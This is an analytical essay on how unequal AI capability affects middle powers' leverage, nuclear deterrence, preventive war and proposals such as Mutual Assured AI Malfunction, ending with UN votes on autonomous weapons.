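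South Korea has a good reason to keep its lead in memory chips, but would probably use it as leverage only in an extreme case. Chips are the country's largest export, and American troops help defend it against nuclear-armed North Korea. Samsung and SK Hynix also need American permission to equip their factories in China. In August 2025 Washington announced that it would end their standing permission, which it later replaced with one-year approvals.

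Brookings advises middle powers not to use their chokepoints to exert pressure at all, because threats would provoke the confrontation they want to avoid. Winter-Levy and colleagues are more interested in leverage, but the two views are compatible in practice. A government can invest in its chokepoint without making threats and leave Washington to judge how much leverage that creates.

### Rapid adoption in Singapore

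Singapore has little land or spare electricity, and it paused approvals for new data centres from 2019 to 2022. It has concentrated on using AI instead. In 2024 the government promised more than S$1 billion over five years for computing, skills and industry, and its 2026 budget added large tax deductions for companies that spend on AI.

More than 60% of working-age people in Singapore use generative AI, but companies have been slower to adopt AI. According to government figures, the share of small and medium-sized firms using AI rose from 4.2% in 2023 to 14.5% in 2024, and the share of larger firms rose from 44% to 62.5%. These figures are old for such a fast-moving field, and a company can use AI somewhere without reorganising work around it. Still, the share of smaller firms using AI more than tripled in one year, which suggests that the policy, or at least the conditions in Singapore,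 worked well.

Singapore also avoids relying on one superpower. The Atlas Institute (2025) describes it as a neutral hub where Google and Meta run research centres alongside Alibaba and Huawei. SEA-LION, Singapore's public programme for Southeast Asian language models, built earlier versions on Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma, then released one built on Alibaba's Qwen in November 2025. The Atlas Institute admits that other countries cannot copy all of this, because Singapore is unusually rich and efficient.

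Adoption does not protect a country from losing the best models, though the research organisation Forethought suggests that it helps a little, because AI companies lose more money by cutting off heavy users. Forethought also proposes that middle powers buy shares in frontier companies once those companies go public. But in June the US government made the decision, not Anthropic. Singapore, with six million people, is too small a market to sway the US government, and its approach works best when the gap is small.

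### The dispute over Europe

The debate about Europe is largely about which of these worlds is coming. *Europe 2031*, a fictional scenario, appeared on 11 June 2026, the day before the US order. In it, a European civil servant fails to persuade her superiors to invest in AI, and five years later the EU is close to falling apart. People affiliated with MIT and Google DeepMind helped write it. It argues that Europe should become the best place to build data centres, with special zones and lighter rules, and get guaranteed access to frontier models in return.

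The scenario assumes that nothing cheaper could replace those models. Caudron's *Why Europe must step out of this AI race* challenges a different weak point, the guarantee. American companies remain subject to American law even when their computers are in Europe, so the more Europe builds with them, the more it depends on Washington. The June order supports this argument.

Caudron, a Belgian technology writer, recommends concentrating on using AI well instead of chasing the frontier. He compares the best models to a Ferrari in Paris, which is very fast but no help to someone organising the city's transport. His argument holds only if a weaker model is usually almost as useful as a stronger one. This is plausible for most of what companies and governments do today, but less so for a hospital whose attackers have a better model than its defenders. It could also become false for scientific research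 if frontier models keep improving quickly.

Leicht's essay "Alliance Engine" proposes a bargain, which Caffarra (2026) describes in *“Middle Power Leverage” is Vassalage with Better Branding*. Europe, which has no frontier models of its own, would combine its industrial data and expertise with American models, and would get access and a share of the profits. For this to work, American companies must need European factories enough to keep offering good terms after the factories have come to rely on them. They might, according to Forethought, because most of what AI must be combined with to create value, such as factories and workers, is outside the United States.

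Cristina Caffarra, a competition economist, thinks the bargain would fail. In *‘Middle Power Leverage’ is a Trap for Europe's Industrial AI*, she argues that profits go to the side with more bargaining power, which depends on what each side could do without the other. A model used inside a manufacturer would take in the company's designs, trade secrets, customer contracts and prices. Once the factory ran on that model and its provider's computers, the manufacturer could no longer leave the provider, and no contract would hold for long as circumstances changed. She compares this with what happened when European companies built on app stores and search engines, expecting fair terms.

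Caffarra's argument depends on switching providers being very hard. She may be right about a factory that has rebuilt its machines around one provider. But she also points out that open-weight models, many of them Chinese, have narrowed the gap with the American frontier. If so, a manufacturer could preserve its ability to switch by keeping control of its data and regularly testing a second model. Her warning is therefore stronger against exclusive deals than against Leicht's general idea, although he has the harder task of showing that companies would insist on such precautions when the exclusive deal is cheaper.

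### Proposals for pooling

Leicht has also made the far more ambitious proposal that allied democracies build frontier models together. He puts the cost at about $500 billion over four years, according to Tom Reed's summary of an interview with him. A company with broad autonomy would run the project, hire leading engineers and give them enormous computing power. Treasuries would have to fund it as they fund warplanes, to have the capability rather than to make a profit.

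The sum, $125 billion a year, would be about 0.4% of the combined economic output of the EU, Britain, Japan, Canada and South Korea. That is a small share, but it is far more than these governments have budgeted for AI so far.

| Government | Main public commitment | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| EU and member states | Up to €10 billion for gigafactories | No winners yet |
| Japan | Reportedly about ¥1 trillion over five years for domestic models | Noetra, a national venture, aims for a first major model around fiscal 2028 |
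| United Kingdom | £2 billion for its AI action plan | Isambard-AI, a supercomputer with 5,448 Nvidia chips, opened in July 2025 |
| Canada | C$2 billion for computing | Up to C$240 million for Cohere, a model developer in Toronto |
| India | ₹104 billion | National models released in February 2026 |
| South Korea | ₩530 billion for national models | Several notable models |

These commitments add up to about $24 billion, or 5% of Leicht's figure. That total excludes some other spending, such as Japan's large subsidies for chip factories, but a fuller count would still fall short.

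Leicht expects the United States to resist with tariffs, less intelligence sharing, a block on Nvidia chips or restrictions on American coding agents. In Reed's account, he would respond by threatening to withhold ASML's machines and other essential supplies. This would be a risky way to begin, because the project would need Nvidia's chips from the first day, while withholding those supplies would take much longer to hurt the United States.

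Brookings proposes a smaller project in which countries would share the expensive parts, such as large training runs and computing power, and each country would build its own applications on top. The project would mainly target robots and industrial AI for hospitals, power grids, railways and ports, where buyers may reject a Chinese controller at any price. Competing with China on price would be hopeless, since it installed 54% of the world's new industrial robots in 2024. Brookings suggests starting with Noetra, which has 44 investors and is developing models for robots. Noetra plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia processors, so the US government could still obstruct it.

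Even this would cost several hundred billion dollars over several years, while Brookings thinks the most plausible European and national funds could provide only tens of billions. Brookings proposes covering part of the gap through public purchasing. EU authorities buy about €2 trillion of goods and services a year, and 1% of that would be twice the public money for the gigafactories. Firm orders helped launch Airbus, which also had a single company responsible for delivering aircraft. Gaia-X, a European cloud project with many members and little capital, spent years on standards and never produced a rival to the American cloud companies.

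### What governments have agreed

The largest agreement these countries have joined is Pax Silica, a US-led declaration on secure supply chains for everything from minerals to AI models. It had 24 signatories by September 2026, including Japan and South Korea. France initially opposed it, but the EU joined in late June, only weeks after the US order cut Europeans off from Anthropic's two newest models.

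Membership in Pax Silica may limit which other initiatives a country can join. In August, Reuters reported that the State Department had drafted a letter warning that countries could not combine Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with Washington's. The immediate target was a Chinese-led AI organisation with 29 founding members, one of which, Kazakhstan, had also signed Pax Silica. But Brookings points out that the wording could also cover a project among middle powers. It isn't known whether the State Department sent the letter.

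Agreements among the middle powers are more modest. Britain, Canada and South Korea take part in the EU's research programme, Horizon Europe, and companies from several non-EU countries may join bids for the gigafactories. In February 2026 Canada and Germany announced a "Sovereign Technology Alliance" to cooperate on AI. None of these arrangements commits money to a joint frontier model.

Britain could try to organise wider cooperation among middle powers. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) argues that other middle powers increasingly see the need for this and that Britain should help. Britain's own partnership with the United States on AI has been disappointing. The two governments signed a Tech Prosperity Deal that covered AI in September 2025, but the United States suspended it three months later over unrelated trade disputes. Britain also holds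 the next presidency of the G20, the group of large economies, and Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) recommends that it seek global safeguards against losing control of AI. Those safeguards would require the United States and China to take part, whereas middle powers could agree to buy from one another without either country.

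## Nuclear deterrence between states with unequal AI

Middle powers are looking for something that would make Washington or Beijing hesitate to cut them off. Nuclear-armed states already have a deterrent of that kind. The US economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, yet the United States cannot force Russia to give way on matters Moscow considers vital, because Russia might respond with nuclear weapons. Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, made this comparison on the 80,000 Hours podcast. If AI could neutralise a rival's nuclear weapons, a lead in AI would bring far more power than a lead in wealth does. They think this is unlikely, as they argued in Foreign Affairs in 2025, but expect the fear of it to be dangerous in itself.

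### Why surviving weapons matter

Nuclear deterrence depends more on how many weapons a state would have left after an attack than on how many it owns. If a rival could destroy all of a state's weapons at once, that state could not carry out a threat to retaliate. Both sides would then have reasons to strike early in a crisis, the stronger to win and the weaker to use its weapons before losing them. If a few weapons are likely to survive, an attacker must expect to lose several cities.

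States protect their nuclear weapons by hardening or hiding them. The United States keeps missiles in underground silos and on submarines, and also has bombers. Russia has all of these and also puts some missiles on large trucks. Britain has only submarines. An attacker would probably combine attempts to destroy the weapons, disable the command system that would order their launch, and shoot down missiles in flight.

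The worry that better technology could weaken nuclear deterrence is older than the current AI boom. Lieber and Press (2017), in *The New Era of Counterforce*, argued that more accurate missiles had made it less useful to harden arsenals, and better sensors had made it less useful to conceal them. They wanted the United States to improve its ability to destroy enemy arsenals and to avoid shrinking its own. Snyder and Pelopidas (2019), in *New Era or New Error?*, replied that Lieber and Press had given no valid technical basis for thinking American submarines were vulnerable.

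*How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (Geist and Lohn, 2018), a RAND Corporation paper, drew on expert workshops to examine the use of AI for tracking enemy weapons and for advising leaders on whether to escalate. According to the summary reproduced by OODA Loop, AI could strain strategic stability by 2040 even if the technology advanced only modestly. AI has since advanced much faster than that, though more in software than in sensors. RAND's announcement, *By 2040, artificial intelligence could upend nuclear stability* (2018), describes AI-controlled doomsday machines as unlikely and identifies the danger as AI that encourages people to take enormous risks.

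### Finding mobile missiles

Crews hide mobile missile launchers under netting and bridges and in tunnels, and move them in short bursts at night or under cloud. The United States probably collects more satellite pictures and intercepted signals than its analysts can examine. AI could search this material much faster, and developers have plenty of images to train it on because states display their launchers in parades.

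The time between sighting a mobile launcher and striking it matters because an attacker would bombard the whole area where the launcher might be. Suppose a truck can drive at 60 km/h and one warhead destroys any truck within 3 kilometres. If 30 minutes pass between the last sighting and the explosion, the truck could be anywhere within 30 kilometres, and covering that circle would take about 100 warheads. If 10 minutes pass, it would take about 11. A land-based missile takes roughly 30 minutes to fly between the United States and Russia. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, says that a submarine's missile on a low trajectory could cover 2,000 kilometres in 10 minutes.

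The same geometry can help the defender, because a truck that drives twice as fast could be anywhere in an area four times as large. Netting over long stretches of road hides where a truck has gone, and in a war the defender could attack the satellites. The defender could also use decoys, which are cheap. If Russia placed 900 decoys among 100 launchers, and AI mistook 10% of the decoys for launchers, the attacker would have 90 false targets to strike as well as the real ones. Edward Geist, who co-wrote the RAND paper, has since argued that AI may help the side that is hiding more than the side that is searching. He calls this a "fog of war machine", according to Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*.

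None of these measures requires AI as good as the attacker's. Any country that can build a nuclear missile can also obtain netting, faster trucks and decoys.

### Finding submarines

Submarines are harder to find because radar hardly penetrates seawater. Navies mostly listen for them, but the sea bends and scatters sound, shipping noise grows every year, and modern submarines are very quiet. Nuclear submarines have collided underwater because neither crew heard the other.

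AI might pick out a submarine's faint signals by combining sonar with other evidence, such as small disturbances in the Earth's magnetic field or a slight wake on the surface. UK Defence Journal describes swarms of hundreds of uncrewed vessels that share what they detect, with software that predicts where a submarine will go next. Pimpale's plan relies on many satellites. Some would look for wakes with radar, and others would use lasers that he says can detect submarines down to 200 metres in clear weather. He concedes that only underwater drones could keep track of a submarine once a satellite had found it.

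Sanchez (2026), in *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”*, examined the technologies in this debate and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. He found that only one, AI applied to the sounds navies already collect, can improve detection, and only gradually. He considers a threat to missile submarines highly unlikely in the coming decades.

Pimpale and Sanchez disagree partly about whether submarines stay hidden because finding them is expensive or because physics limits detection. Pimpale believes that enough cheap satellites could expose them. But if a slow submarine at depth leaves no wake that radar can distinguish from ordinary waves, adding satellites will not reveal it. Sanchez's case is stronger for existing sensors, but his forecast for decades ahead deserves less confidence because AI may speed up research into new ones.

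Geography also affects how well submarines can hide. From the 1960s to the 1980s the US Navy was fairly good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain to reach the open Atlantic. Russian missile submarines can now stay closer to home. Clark and Walton, of the Hudson Institute, warn that sensors, aircraft and mines around such protected waters could stop American submarines from following them. Stefanick (2025), in *Undersea nuclear forces*, argues more generally that new technology can protect submarines as well as help find them. According to Winter-Levy, Stefanick expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least 20 years.

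### Missile defence and command systems

A defence against a large nuclear attack has to track hundreds of objects moving at about 20 times the speed of sound, distinguish warheads from decoys and hit the right ones in less than half an hour. AI could help with the tracking and sorting. But it would need data on enemy decoys, and a rival that knows others are watching its missile tests can make those tests misleading. Winter-Levy mentions a possible American system that would cost around $3.5 trillion over 20 years and might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's.

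Cost has always favoured the attacker. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the defender runs out of money first. Pimpale expects AI to reverse this by the mid-2030s by automating most of the engineering and paperwork, which could make military hardware ten times cheaper. His evidence supports a smaller saving. At the two rocket companies he examines, research and overheads account for roughly half to two-thirds of spending, so eliminating both would cut costs by a factor of two or three. Pimpale argues that parts and manufacturing would get cheaper too, which is plausible but harder to show.

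He also assumes that the lagging state's costs would stay the same. Open-weight models have recently been only months behind the frontier, while a network of thousands of interceptors would take years to build. A rival could therefore use similar AI to make cheaper missiles and decoys before the network was finished. Russia would gain less from this than most states because it has few chips.

Attacking the command system may be a better use for AI, because AI is already very good at finding flaws in software. The US nuclear command system consists of more than 150 separate systems, and other nuclear powers also keep backups, some in bunkers about 700 metres underground. Pimpale doubts that hackers could take over a warning system outright but thinks they could confuse or delay it. Even a short delay would help an attacker whose missiles were already in flight. However, an attacker cannot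 test its malware on the real network without risking discovery, and the victim might take the intrusion for the start of a nuclear attack.

Destroying the leadership may not prevent retaliation either. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which the commander opens after concluding that a nuclear attack has destroyed the country. It may contain an order to retaliate.

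### The arithmetic of survival

Suppose an attacker destroys each of N launchers with probability p, and the outcomes are independent, so that finding one launcher does not make it easier to find the next. On average, N(1 − p) launchers survive. The attacker destroys all N launchers with probability p^N, so the chance that at least one survives is 1 − p^N.

If an attacker has a 97% chance of destroying each of 100 launchers, three survive on average, and the chance that at least one survives is about 95%. To have a 90% chance of destroying all 100, the attacker would need about a 99.9% chance of destroying each one. A single submarine on patrol has only a 3% chance of surviving if the attacker also has a 97% chance of destroying it.

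Assuming that each launcher's survival is independent favours the defender, because one new method of analysing satellite pictures could expose every launcher at once. Suppose the method has a 97% chance of letting the attacker destroy all 100 launchers and a 3% chance of failing, so that all 100 survive. The average number of survivors is still three, but the chance that any survive drops from 95% to 3%.

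| Force | Chance of destroying each | Average survivors | Chance that at least one survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 launchers, independent | 97% | 3 | 95% |
| 100 launchers, all exposed by one method | 97% | 3 | 3% |
| 1 submarine on patrol | 97% | 0.03 | 3% |
| 2 submarines, independent | 97% | 0.06 | 6% |
| 1 submarine, if the sea stays opaque | 10% | 0.9 | 90% |

A shared weakness makes an attacker much more likely to destroy every launcher, but it also makes failure much worse. If each launcher's survival is independent of the others', an attacker that fails will usually face a handful of launchers. If the attacker relies on one method to find them all and the defender defeats it with a trick, the attacker faces all 100.

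A surviving launcher still has to receive an order and get its missile past any defences. In the independent example, if each launcher had one missile with one warhead and interceptors stopped half the missiles, the chance of at least one warhead arriving would be 78%.

Strategists disagree about whether three surviving weapons out of 100 are enough to deter an attack. According to Winter-Levy, most academics think they are, because no political aim is worth losing several cities. *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*, from NIDS, the research institute of Japan's defence ministry, describes an optimistic school that thinks even a vulnerable arsenal deters strongly. US policy, however, has long reflected the view that losing two cities is very different from losing 20, so the ability to limit the damage is worth having. On that view, AI could matter a great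 deal even if it never made a perfect attack possible.

### Russia, France, Britain and the smaller arsenals

Russia faces a large AI gap with the United States, but it has well over 100 mobile launchers as well as silos and submarines. A method that finds mobile launchers from space doesn't help find submarines. Suppose one breakthrough has a 97% chance of exposing every mobile launcher, and the United States has an even chance of sinking each of two submarines at sea. Leaving the silos aside, the chance that something survives is 1 − 0.97 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 76%. Different kinds of weapons therefore protect Russia better than more of the same kind.

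Britain has four missile submarines and keeps at least one at sea at all times. Those in port are easy targets, so after a surprise attack Britain's ability to retaliate could depend on a single vessel, although that vessel carries enough warheads to devastate a large country. France also keeps at least one submarine at sea, and has nuclear missiles for its aircraft. Both countries have too few submarines for numbers to offer much protection if those at sea became easy to detect.

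But the AI gap that matters is between likely enemies. Britain and France mainly want to deter Russia, whose AI is far weaker than that of their American ally. Russia could download a Chinese model to process sonar recordings, but would still need the sensors and a navy able to follow a submarine into the Atlantic. Britain and France have more reason to worry about China's progress, and about Russia getting access to it.

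North Korea is in the weakest position. It has a small arsenal and no dependable submarine force, and it faces the country with the most AI. American missile defences are designed for an arsenal of about that size. Even so, the United States and South Korea have not been able to make North Korea give up its weapons, although together they have a thousand times its wealth.

India and Pakistan are both far from the AI frontier, but a modest AI advantage could matter between them because their missiles can arrive within minutes. Pakistan relies heavily on mobile launchers and has no missile submarines. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* warns that autonomous weapons might attack nuclear-related sites and provoke nuclear retaliation. It cites an Indian attack in the 2025 war as an example of such a strike.

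### Leaders and untested systems

A leader considering a disarming attack would have to trust a system that nobody had ever tried. Engineers can test a missile or a sonar, but they cannot rehearse the simultaneous destruction of all of another country's launchers and submarines. Lalwani imagines officials telling a president that AI has located all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty. The president would have to believe that it had identified every decoy, and risk American cities on that belief. The United States did not attack the Soviet Union between 1945 and 1949, when no other country had nuclear weapons and the risk to Americans was much smaller.

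This doubt is a good reason to expect restraint, but less so in a war. A leader who already expects the other side to fire may accept a plan with a 90% chance of success that would have seemed reckless before the war. AI could also make such a leader overconfident, a concern RAND raised in 2018.

Much depends on whether AI improves faster than threatened states can adapt. A rival can see a new fleet of satellites or interceptors for years before it is complete, which gives it time to respond, but it cannot see better software for analysing existing pictures. Winter-Levy thinks there could therefore be short periods when a rival doesn't know that its launchers have become easier to find. The secrecy may be just as dangerous when no breakthrough has happened, because a nervous government cannot rule one out.

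### How a lagging state might respond

The simplest response is to build more launchers, warheads and decoys. This is expensive, and rivals will probably build more weapons too, but it gives nobody a reason to fire quickly.

Other measures may protect the arsenal but also make accidents more likely. A state may adopt launch on warning, which means firing when its sensors report incoming missiles, before any have landed. This makes silo missiles harder to destroy but leaves leaders only minutes to check whether the alarm is real. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. A state that fears hackers may let lower-ranking commanders decide on their own whether to launch, or keep its submarines out of radio contact for longer. It could also automate retaliation, so that killing its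 leaders would not prevent a counterstrike.

A weaker state can also threaten to use nuclear weapons earlier, especially if it expects to lose a conventional war against an army with better drones and command software. In November 2024, Russia widened its conditions for nuclear use to include a mass attack across its border by aircraft, missiles or drones. The war in Ukraine explains that change better than AI does, but the change shows that Moscow turns to nuclear threats when its conventional forces are under strain.

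A state may take any of these steps because of what it believes AI can do. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues that beliefs about technological progress affect how much risk countries will accept in adding AI to their nuclear systems. If Russia put its missiles on higher alert because of an American tracking system that did not work, the danger of an accidental launch would be as great as if the system worked. A lagging state could instead try to sabotage the leader's AI projects or negotiate limits on them.

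### Perimeter and Poseidon

Russia already has one system intended to guarantee retaliation. The Soviet Union put Perimeter, known in the West as Dead Hand, into service in 1985. If an attack destroyed the leadership, Perimeter could launch rockets that would fly over the country and broadcast firing orders to the surviving missiles. In 2011 the commander of Russia's missile forces, Sergei Karakaev, said publicly that Perimeter was still on duty.

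Accounts differ on how automatic Perimeter is. Winter-Levy describes it as designed to trigger retaliation automatically. David Hoffman's history *The Dead Hand* (2009), which draws on a Soviet officer who worked on the system, says that Soviet planners considered full automation but left the last decision to a few officers in a deep bunker. These officers could act only if the leadership had switched the system on in advance, they had lost contact with the leadership, and sensors had detected nuclear explosions. Hoffman's account is more detailed, but it describes the 1980s. Reports that Perimeter now runs on modern AI, or that it can start a war by itself, are rumour.

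Poseidon is a large, uncrewed, nuclear-powered torpedo that Russia has designed to cross an ocean and carry a nuclear warhead to an enemy coast. Vladimir Putin presented it in March 2018, and in October 2025 he announced that it had run on its nuclear reactor for the first time in a test. The figures for its range and speed come from Russia. Media reports and Russian television have described a 100-megaton warhead and a radioactive tsunami that would drown whole countries, but no test has shown either.

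Russia's nuclear torpedo has to steer itself for days, but that doesn't mean it decides whether to attack. It is designed to get around missile defences, which cannot stop a weapon that travels underwater. Russia began work on it long before the current AI boom, because it feared that American interceptors might one day make its missiles useless. A country far behind in AI can build such a weapon if it has good nuclear engineers.

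### Pledges of human control and the UN vote

The United Nations has recorded pledges about human control from four of the nine nuclear-armed states. On 16 November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". France and Britain have promised human control and involvement in all actions critical to "informing and executing sovereign decisions". Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, sees a growing international consensus that AI must never replace human judgement in launching nuclear weapons.

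The French and British wording covers more because it includes the information leaders receive. Under the American and Chinese pledge, AI could detect an attack, assess it and recommend a response, as long as a person gave the order. A president with ten minutes to decide may simply accept the recommendation. *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus*, from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, adds that developers have only limited data for training and testing such systems because nuclear command is so sensitive.

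The UN General Assembly resolution *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence into command, control* (1 December 2025) cites both pledges but no such pledge from Russia. It demands human control and oversight over the whole nuclear command system and urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies ruling out AI that starts a nuclear launch by itself. The Assembly adopted it by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. According to the United Nations, the nine opponents were Russia, the United States, Britain, France, Israel, North Korea, Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. China, India and Pakistan abstained, so no nuclear-armed state voted for it.

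Their reasons differed. Russia said that the nuclear powers should discuss the matter among themselves first. Britain, France and the United States objected that the text ignored the possible benefits of AI in nuclear command, and China gave a similar reason. Pakistan complained that the resolution left out other nuclear risks from AI and overlooked differences in how states run their command systems and what they disclose about them.

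Britain, France and the United States had all promised not to let machines launch nuclear weapons, so their votes against the resolution do not imply support for doing so. They were probably protecting their secrecy and their freedom to use AI for warning and analysis. The resolution is not legally binding, and no outsider can check how much a Russian or American officer relies on software. The resolution did put the subject on the Assembly's agenda for 2026.

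## Preventive attack, threats of sabotage and arms control

A state that expects to fall behind its rival may decide to fight while it can still win. Political scientists call this preventive war, as distinct from a pre-emptive attack on an enemy that seems about to strike. In 1914 several German generals feared that Russia's army and railways would be too strong for them by about 1917 and preferred to fight sooner.

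War destroys things that both sides want, so there is usually a bargain that both would prefer to fighting. Robert Powell, an American political scientist, explained in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) why states may fail to reach that bargain even when each knows exactly how strong the other is. A rising state can offer generous terms today, but it can demand new ones once it is stronger, and no court can hold it to its promise.

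### The commitment problem in numbers

Suppose a rising state and a declining state are dividing a prize worth 1 a year, such as the income from a disputed region. The declining state would win a war with probability p1 this year and p2 from next year on. Fighting costs it a fraction c of the prize, and the victor keeps the prize for good. A prize worth 1 next year is worth δ today, where δ is between 0 and 1, so a prize of 1 every year is worth 1/(1−δ) in total.

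If the declining state fights now, it can expect (p1−c)/(1−δ). If it waits, the most its rival can offer this year is the whole prize. From next year, the rival has to offer only what the declining state could then get by fighting. The declining state therefore fights if

(p1−c)/(1−δ) > 1 + δ(p2−c)/(1−δ)

With δ = 0.9, c = 0.1 and p1 = 0.5, fighting now is worth 4 to the state. If its chance of winning will fall from 0.5 to 0.4, waiting is worth at most 3.7, so it attacks. If the chance will fall only to 0.45, waiting can be worth 4.15, so a peaceful bargain exists. The state attacks if its chance of winning will fall below about 0.43.

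The speed of the decline matters as much as its size. If the chance of winning fell to 0.45 next year and to 0.4 the year after, fighting next year would be worth 3.5. The rising state could offer a deal worth that much, so waiting now could again be worth 4.15 and the states would have no reason to fight. So a lead in AI that grows over decades should be much less dangerous than one that opens in a year.

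The declining state can be the one with better AI. Because open-weight models follow the frontier closely, a leader may expect its military advantage to shrink and want to use it before that happens.

### What the model leaves out

The most important omission is nuclear weapons. If a fight between two nuclear-armed states could destroy several cities in each, c is greater than 1 and an attacker should expect a net loss, however likely victory is. Even with conventional weapons, the fall to 0.4 would no longer lead to war if the losses from fighting equalled 40% of the prize. Preventive war between nuclear powers is therefore plausible mainly if one of them thinks it can destroy the other's arsenal, or fears that it will soon lose its own ability to retaliate. American officials considered attacking China's nuclear programme before its first test in 1964, and Soviet officials raised the idea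 in 1969, when China had few weapons, but neither country attacked.

The model also assumes that both states know p1 and p2, but nobody knows how much a lead in AI changes the chance of winning a war. A government might wait because the danger is unproven, or attack because it overestimates the danger.

Finally, the model assumes that victory permanently ends the contest. Bombing a data centre does not erase copies of an AI model stored elsewhere or what its engineers know. In 1981 Israel destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor, and the historian Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer concluded from Iraqi sources that the attack pushed Saddam Hussein into a larger, secret weapons programme. The model also omits other choices open to a declining state, such as copying its rival's technology, finding an ally or trying to slow the rival down. In the example above, sabotage that kept p2 at 0.45 instead of 0.4 would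 remove the reason for war.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes to build deterrence on that last option. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote it with Eric Schmidt, formerly Google's chief executive, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. Under what they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), states hold back from seeking dominance through AI because they expect rivals to sabotage any such project before it succeeds. They think the major powers are already in roughly this position, because AI projects are so easy to damage.

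A rival carrying out the threat would begin by spying, then use covert cyberattacks to spoil training runs. Malware might corrupt a few calculations so that a model learns badly and its engineers spend weeks looking for a mistake in their own code. Later steps are open cyberattacks on power or cooling and, at the extreme, missile strikes on data centres. The proposal recommends that states make these steps clear to one another in advance and build large data centres far from cities, so that an attack on one does not become a general war.

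MAIM is named after mutual assured destruction, under which a nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack that everyone would notice. MAIM instead requires a state to act first, against a project that has not yet harmed anyone, based on what its spies report.

Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist, criticised this idea in the online magazine AI Frontiers in 2025, arguing that a state could miss a real breakthrough or attack a harmless project. Satellites can show a data centre's cooling equipment and power lines but not what its chips are calculating, and a better training method may bring a large advance without any new buildings. Peter Wildeford, a researcher on AI policy, added that there is no obvious moment to act because AI improves gradually, with no event comparable to a missile launch.

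Hendrycks and his colleague Adam Khoja replied that deterrence has never needed perfect information or an exact red line. The Cold War had plenty of ambiguity too. They consider AI companies easy to spy on. The project they worry about most, in which AI systems do AI research without people, would need a lot of computing power, so its size would be hard to hide, though its purpose might not be. Their argument is stronger for a huge government project than for a company that gradually hands over its research to AI.

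Critics also doubt that sabotage would achieve enough. The Stuxnet computer worm, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, wrecked roughly 1,000 Iranian centrifuges around 2010, but Iran replaced them fairly quickly. An AI company can keep backups of its model and resume training from the last good copy. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued that MAIM could deter only if states drew their red lines well before a dangerous capability appeared, so that they had time to act. Supporters can answer that repeated attacks, each causing months of delay, might make the race pointless without stopping a project permanently. Iranian drones disrupted normal service at Amazon's data centres in the Gulf for months.

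The RAND analysts Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr were sceptical of comparing MAIM to nuclear deterrence. If every state expects sabotage, each has a reason to hide its work, scatter its computers and prepare to strike back, which makes its rivals more suspicious. MAIM seems plausible as a description of covert hacking, which states do anyway, but much less convincing as a stable arrangement that includes missile strikes.

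### Who could make the threat

Russia is well equipped to spy. Its hackers entered several US government departments through SolarWinds software in 2020, and Microsoft disclosed in January 2024 that a Russian group had read the emails of some of the company's senior executives. Russia also has little AI of its own to lose if the United States retaliates in kind, so covert sabotage is less risky for it than for China.

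An open Russian attack on a data centre in Texas would be an attack on the United States, so Moscow could credibly threaten one only if it believed its survival was at stake, perhaps because AI was about to expose its nuclear forces. Slowing American laboratories would also give China an advantage. Russia could hardly sabotage Chinese developers as well, since most Russian companies build on their models.

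The EU is less able to threaten anyone. It has no spy service or cyber force of its own, though some members do. Dutch intelligence, for instance, broke into a Russian hacking group's network in 2014 and warned Washington about the group's operations. European governments seem very unlikely to sabotage American laboratories, since their own companies use those laboratories' models and American troops help defend Europe. Restrictions on ASML's machines would work more slowly than sabotage, but a government could announce them openly and lift them later.

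Other states could also damage AI projects. North Korea has capable hackers, and many of its citizens have obtained remote jobs at American technology firms under false identities. Iran can hit data centres within range of its drones. But neither could easily tell a decisive training run from an ordinary one, so they would struggle to judge whether an attack was worthwhile.

It is also doubtful that the threat of sabotage would be "mutual" when AI power is so unequal. The state with the best models can use them to protect its own laboratories and break into others. A lagging state's threat would therefore be weakest when its rival was far ahead, which is when it would need the threat most.

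### The votes at the United Nations

Agreed limits could also slow a dangerous shift in power. Governments have discussed limits on autonomous weapons the longest, mostly in the UN General Assembly, which can pass non-binding resolutions by majority, and the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), whose 128 member states decide by consensus.

The table gives votes in the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament. The 2023 counts come from the United Nations. Those for 2024 and 2025 come from the campaign group Stop Killer Robots (*161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* for 2024 and *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* for 2025). The 2026 counts come from a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (2026).

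| Vote | For | Against | Abstaining | Opponents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 | Belarus, India, Mali, Niger, Russia |
| 5 November 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 | Belarus, North Korea, Russia |
| 6 November 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 | Russia and the United States among them |
| 29 October 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 | Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |

Support has held up although the resolutions have become more demanding. The first asked the secretary-general for a report, while the 2026 text called on CCW members to start negotiating. Russia has opposed all four. The United States supported the first two and opposed the last two. China abstained in 2023 and 2026, and the UAE abstained in 2023.

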